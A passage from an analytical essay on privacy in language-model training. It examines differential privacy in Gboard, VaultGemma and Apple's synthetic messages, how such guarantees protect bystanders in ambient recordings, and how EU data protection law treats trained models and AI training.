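| Apple's synthetic messages | Signals sent by one device | Not stated in Apple's 2025 account | Not stated |

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses small language models to suggest and correct words. Google trained them by federated learning, in which phones compute changes to the model from their own text and send only those changes to a server. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes clipping each phone's change, adding noise and limiting how often a phone could take part. The privacy guarantee applies to each device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two people. In tests on live users, people picked the private US English model's suggestions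 0.39 per cent less often than those of its unprotected predecessor. By July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had differential privacy, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

Google has since changed the system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that upload encrypted training text to secure server hardware. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the text, so outsiders can check how Google adds the noise. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model trained this way performed about as well as the production model, with a third of the privacy loss by the measure Google uses. Under a standard conversion, ε is at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the production model, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

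The formal guarantee has improved, but the typed text itself now leaves the phone. Encryption is meant to keep Google's staff from reading it, though Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known limitations. Their models have at most 10 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot needs.

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, after training all one billion of its parameters with differential privacy from the start. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), each training step used about 518,000 sequences. Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples to see whether it would produce the next 50. The test detected no memorization, whereas earlier Gemma models all showed some.

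The loss of quality was large. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) compares the model's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Ramesh and colleagues had it write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and found that the original articles supported 39.5 per cent of its claims, against 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. Its score was barely higher than GPT-2 XL's 39.1 per cent, even though Google's training data probably included the articles and GPT-2 XL was released before they existed. Private models in the study often made up facts they had failed to learn instead of leaving them out. If someone asked such a model about the dinner guest, it might name a disease she does not have, which could harm her without violating differential privacy.

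VaultGemma's unit of protection, a sequence of 1,024 tokens, would also suit recorded conversation badly. An hour of talk is about 9,000 words, or roughly 12 sequences, so a diagnosis that came up throughout dinner could fall in several of them. Some documents appeared up to seven times in Google's own data, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. For a secret in seven sequences, the basic bound is ε = 14, a factor of 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna say that the model has essentially not learned a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain. They recommend user-level protection where it is clear which data belongs to which user.

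**Apple's synthetic messages.** Apple uses private statistics to choose training data instead of training on people's messages. In 2025 it described this method for e-mail summaries. A language model writes many artificial e-mails, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple converts each one into a list of numbers representing features such as topic and length, and sends these lists to some devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device picks the list that most closely matches a few recent e-mails and reports its choice with noise added. Apple learns which artificial e-mails are chosen most often across all devices and can use them to create training or test data.

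Here the device adds noise before sending anything, so Apple does not need to see the true answer. This is called local differential privacy, and it requires many participants. If a device picked one of 1,000 artificial e-mails and used the simplest method at ε = 2, it would report its true choice only about 0.7 per cent of the time, and each of the other 999 about 0.1 per cent of the time. Only choices shared by a great many devices would stand out. For a related feature that makes custom emoji, Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it.

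Apple's 2025 account gives no ε or δ, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the privacy guarantee is, and it includes no measure of quality. Apple's older *Differential Privacy Overview* sets a privacy budget for each contribution and limits how many contributions a user can make, so one person's total budget depends on both numbers.

### Whose secret is it?

Brown and colleagues accept the mathematics of differential privacy but question what it means for language. The definition requires someone to divide the data into units, but people's secrets do not stay within a single unit. In their example of Alice's divorce, user-level protection covers everything Alice wrote but not what Bob wrote to Charlie about her. Treating each conversation as a unit would group Bob's replies to Alice with her messages, but his chat with Charlie would still be a separate unit.

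Training text can contain secrets about people who wrote none of it. Brown and colleagues found an Enron e-mail in which an employee sent a colleague his own wife's social security number to arrange insurance. User-level differential privacy would apply its guarantee to the husband because he wrote the e-mail, even though the number is his wife's.

Brown and colleagues also argue that information does not need less protection just because it is widely shared. The guarantee weakens as more people mention a fact, which makes sense for the capital of France. But about 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publishing anything, and it was still a secret. Privacy depends on who was supposed to know, which cannot be determined from the number of records. Ideally, a guarantee would cover each secret wherever it appeared, but the developer would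 then have to recognise every mention of it. Differential privacy is attractive largely because developers do not have to judge what is sensitive.

### A bystander on many devices

The problem is worse for ambient recording than for e-mail, because the person speaking is often not the user. Suppose ten of the guest's friends own pendants, and each pendant records somebody mentioning her illness. The company trains a model with user-level protection at ε = 2, counting each owner as a user. If only the host's own pendant records him discussing his depression, even every day for a year, all of those recordings together are protected at ε = 2. The guest has no account and her illness appears in ten users' data, so the basic bound for her is ε = 20.

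Two pendants would double her ε to 4, which corresponds to a factor of about 55 (e⁴). The company could compensate by training at ε = 0.2 per owner, which would keep her total at 2 across ten pendants. But the model would perform worse, and the limit of ten is arbitrary, since a teacher or a barista might appear on hundreds of devices.

The company could instead make each bystander a unit, grouping every recording in which she speaks or someone mentions her. It would then have to recognise her voice and name across strangers' recordings, which raises the same problem as searching Meta's files for a bystander's face. More modestly, it could group recordings made at the same place and time. If three guests wore pendants to one dinner, their recordings would count as a single unit. This would help protect her in that evening's recordings, but not in recordings of the guests talking about her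 the following week.

### Why a limit on leakage still helps

Brown and colleagues concede that training with differential privacy is better for individual users than training without it, and note that the true leakage is often lower than the proven limit. The guest's protection depends largely on how often people mention her illness. If she tells one friend, and only his pendant records it, user-level protection at ε = 2 gives her a real guarantee, as it does for many incidental disclosures. Ordinary fine-tuning gives no such guarantee. In the 2026 canary study by Schwarzschild and colleagues, one screenshot model memorized codes after only four appearances, even though the codes were hidden from its input.

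Differentially private training may protect against more than is necessary. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that it defends against someone who holds the model's weights, while most users of a deployed model see only its replies. The paper also notes that computing a separate gradient for every record takes much more time and memory than ordinary training. The extra time and memory are easier to justify for a model like VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download, than for one that stays on a company's servers. But thieves can steal a company's weights, or the company can decide to release them later, and it cannot add the guarantee to a finished model.

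Differentially private training may also reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. Clipping shortens the largest gradients most, and these tend to come from records the model predicts poorly, such as speech in a rare accent. A privately trained voice assistant could therefore bring the least benefit to people whose speech current assistants already handle worst.

### What the limit cannot justify

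As with refusal training, lowering the risk of leakage does not make it appropriate to use the guest's transcript. The guarantee covers only the finished model, so it does not protect the stored transcript or prevent a reviewer from reading it. A company that trained at ε = 0.1 on recordings it had promised to delete would still have broken its promise.

Besides limiting leakage, the designs of Gboard and Apple's synthetic messages restrict who receives the text. In Apple's system, e-mails stay on the device, and only people who have agreed to share analytics take part. Their correspondents have not agreed, and a device may compare the artificial messages with an e-mail that a correspondent sent in confidence. Few correspondents would have much reason to object, though, because only a noisy choice among the artificial messages leaves the device. Google's phones take part unless the owner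 opts out, so Google has a weaker claim to permission, although Gboard has a published ε.

People can make a small ε one of their conditions for sharing their speech. The guest might accept ε = 1 for research on how multiple sclerosis affects speech but refuse it for a shopping assistant.

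## European data protection law: when a trained model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recording in which a dinner guest names her illness is personal data, but it is less clear whether a model trained on that recording is too. If the model is personal data, she may be able to demand that the company erase her details from it, and anyone who runs it needs a legal ground for processing those details. Otherwise, her rights cover the recording and the model's replies but not its weights.

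The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. Ireland's authority asked for the Opinion because the authorities had no common position. The authorities must take account of it, but it does not decide any particular case.

### When a model is anonymous

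According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, and regulators have to judge each one separately. A model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate her voice never is, because it exists to reproduce information about her. Any other model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of both of these events is "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

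- someone extracts her personal data directly from the model, for instance by analysing its weights;
- someone obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone from the model. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and what the person questioning the model already knows. A neighbour who knows the guest's name and has seen her walking with a stick can ask a more specific question than a stranger could. A model that anyone can download needs stronger protection against identification than one that only employees can use, although the developer must also consider the risk that an internal model will leak.

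The test protects each individual, so a low average risk is not enough. The developer of a model like the one Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned on medical conversations could not defend it by pointing to the many people whose e-mail addresses it failed to predict. But the EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It says it is crucial for regulators to look for differential privacy, but does not say what ε would be low enough.

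A developer who claims that a model is anonymous should hold evidence of:

- how it chose its sources, and which ones it excluded;
- how it filtered, pseudonymised or reduced personal data before training;
- which training methods it used to limit memorization;
- what it did to keep personal data out of replies;
- who tested the model against known attacks, such as membership inference and regurgitation, and with what results;
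- its risk assessments and any advice from its data protection officer.

Output filters and refusal training help with only half of the legal test, since neither stops someone who has the weights. The EDPB also warns that passing an attack test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the company has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. This helps the guest, because a regulator, unlike an outside auditor, can make the company prove its case.

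### Hamburg's contrary view

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that no language model stores personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) uses the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). Before training, software splits her name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model then learns how tokens relate to one another, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". The authority argues that a fragment such as "ller" doesn't point to a particular person or to something of theirs, unlike the IP addresses, vehicle numbers and exam answers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data.

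The authority made a separate argument about extraction, based on the court's case law, under which a means of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise and money. Some apparently extracted details will be lucky guesses, and researchers need the original training data to confirm that they have recovered something real. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

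The point about guesses is sound, as the experiments on fine-tuned models showed. I find the argument from tokens weak, because an ordinary text file also stores the sentence about Mia Müller as a row of numbers, none of which is about her. The EDPB observes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The HmbBfDI answers that a key can restore all of an encrypted text, while nothing can restore a model's whole training set. That is true, but the guest is worried about one sentence, and models do reproduce some sentences from their training data.

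The argument from effort is better, but it depends on facts that differ between models and change over time. If a model has memorized the guest's diagnosis and readily repeats it, a stranger can get it just by asking. He can also pass the answer on without checking it against the training data. The variation between models and over time favours the EDPB's case-by-case approach over a general rule.

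*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, proposes a position between the two, in which the model is assessed from the viewpoint of the people who write the prompts and see the output. The same model might then contain personal data when the guest's neighbours use it, but not when a factory uses it to sort invoices. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since opened a consultation on AI models, noting that they can reproduce personal information verbatim.

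Even on Hamburg's view, training itself must comply with the GDPR, so a company still needs a legal ground for using the guest's recording.

### Legitimate interest

Consent is one possible ground. A company that cannot ask the people in its data will usually claim a legitimate interest instead, which has to pass three steps:

1. The interest is lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
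2. The processing is necessary, so no less intrusive method would serve the purpose as effectively.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not override the company's interest.

Reasonable expectations matter most at the third step. The EDPB wants regulators to consider whether the data was public, how the person is connected to the company, what the service does, where the data came from and whether the person knows the data is online. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people expect it. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment about Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing, particularly if the user was a child.

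A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards, but only those that go beyond its existing legal duties count. It might replace real names with false ones, leave time between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, or let people opt out without giving a reason.

Developers don't always fail the test. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court provisionally accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. The posts were public, and users could object or make them private.

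### The guest's remark under the GDPR

The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. A host who records a dinner at home so he can search it later is probably exempt, which would leave the guest with no claim against him under the GDPR. But in 2014 the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not protect a man whose home security camera also filmed a public footpath, so someone who wears a recording pendant on a bus may not be exempt either.

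The host's exemption does not cover the company that supplies the pendant. When the company trains a model on his recordings, it is pursuing its own purpose and needs its own legal basis. California's judges similarly distinguish a vendor that acts as its customer's tool from one that acts as a third party.

The company should pass the first step of the legitimate-interest test, since better speech recognition is a real and lawful aim. At the second step, it would have to explain why recordings of paid speakers or invented dinner conversations would not be enough. It could reply that people who know they are performing don't interrupt each other or mumble as friends do. That argument has some force, but it better supports collecting a modest sample than using every customer's evening conversations.

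It will probably fail at the third step. The guest has no relationship with the company, did not make her remark public, and may not know that the pendant exists. Most of the recommended safeguards, such as an opt-out, also require knowledge of the recording that she lacks. Replacing her name would help, though her friends could still recognise her story. The HmbBfDI reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about training on recordings of bystanders made by Meta's glasses.

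Her diagnosis creates a further obstacle because the GDPR prohibits processing health data, along with data about such things as religion, political opinions and sex life, unless one of a few exceptions applies. The EDPB did not analyse this rule but noted that the Court of Justice reads it strictly. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. One exception covers information that a person has clearly chosen to make accessible to the general public, but telling people at a dinner table does not qualify. The exception for explicit consent does not apply either, because nobody asked her for it.

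Taken literally, this would rule out training on almost any long recording of private conversation, because most groups of friends mention someone's health, politics or love life during an evening together.

### Models trained unlawfully

If a company has already trained on the guest's remark without a legal ground, a regulator can fine the company, suspend the processing or order it to erase the affected data. Where erasing part of the data is impossible, the regulator can order the company to delete the whole training set or the model, if that is proportionate, though retraining may be enough. These powers go further than the American order on Alexa recordings, which let Amazon keep models it had built before a deletion.

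The EDPB distinguishes three situations for the later use of such a model:

- **The same company runs it, and it still contains personal data.** The regulator decides case by case whether this use is lawful. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it.
- **Another company runs it, and it still contains personal data.** That company should have checked how the developer trained the model, for instance whether the data came from a breach or whether a court had found a violation.
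- **The developer has made the model anonymous.** The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) would treat every language model much like an anonymous one. In its view, the developer is responsible for unlawful training, but using the finished model remains lawful.

The rule for anonymous models could let a company benefit from unlawful training. A company might train on recordings it had promised to delete, use enough differential privacy to make the model anonymous, and keep selling a product that those recordings improved. Regulators can still punish the training, and the EDPB does not rule out an order to delete the model, but such an order would be harder to defend as proportionate if the model doesn't reveal anyone's personal information. National law may be stricter. Italy,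 for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for AI training and narrow the definition of personal data. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes an April 2026 draft in which member states rejected the provision on training. But on 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that includes the training provision.

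The table compares current law with that position, as described by Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.

| | Current law | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI training | Companies often claim legitimate interest, but its use is disputed | A new Article 88bis confirms that they may rely on it; the balancing test remains |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Permitted if it is there only incidentally; the company must delete what it finds or, if it cannot, keep it out of replies and away from third parties |
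| Definition of personal data | Information relating to an identifiable person | Same wording, but a new Article 25a says that pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party who cannot identify the people in it |

The privacy organisation noyb reads the text much more harshly, and claims in *AI* (2026) that it would make processing personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Cornelißen's account seems more likely to be right about the balancing test, because that test is part of the legal ground Article 88bis refers to. But noyb has a good point about the promised safeguards, which mostly restate existing rights and duties.

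The right to object is one of them. Under the existing rule, the guest would have to give reasons relating to her particular situation, and the company could refuse if it had compelling grounds. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* adds that the right is largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model.

For ambient recordings, the new exception for sensitive data could matter more than Article 88bis. A company that records dinners isn't looking for diagnoses, but it knows it will record some. If "incidental" covers whatever a company did not specifically seek, the exception would remove the strongest protection dinner guests have now. If the term excludes sensitive data that a company could easily foresee, makers of recording pendants could hardly use the exception.

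Article 25a raises a problem already seen with the baker's e-mail in the coding-agent log. A software company might replace her name and sell the log to an AI laboratory. The laboratory could argue that it has no means of identifying her, although her neighbours could identify her from the rest of the e-mail. The data would become personal again if the laboratory passed it to someone who could identify her, but the laboratory may not realise that this has happened, because it doesn't know who she is.

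None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions will then negotiate with the Commission.

### Reasonable expectations and contextual norms

Like Nissenbaum's description of an information flow, the EDPB's factors include who supplied the information, who received it, and the setting in which it was shared. The GDPR also covers reuse inside one company, which her five parameters miss, because training needs its own legal ground even if the transcript never leaves the server. Unlike American wiretap law, the GDPR protects people who are discussed in their absence.

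Nissenbaum starts from a presumption against a new data flow that breaks a norm, whereas under the GDPR an unmet expectation is one factor in a balancing test, which the company first carries out itself.

That balance compares the company's interests with those of the people in the data, so the purposes of a setting also have no obvious place in it. If guests stop confiding in each other because any of them might be wearing a microphone, friendships suffer even among people who have never been recorded. The EDPB comes close to recognizing this harm when it warns that mass data collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves, but it treats the harm as a risk to each person's freedom of expression.

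Expectations can also shift in the companies' favour. The EDPB does not treat a privacy policy as proof of what people expect, which gives some protection against context gaming. That may not be enough once pendants are common and every guest has heard that the makers train on what the pendants record. Guests would then be protected only if regulators took "reasonably" to refer to what guests are entitled to expect from an evening with friends, rather than what they have learned to predict about technology companies.
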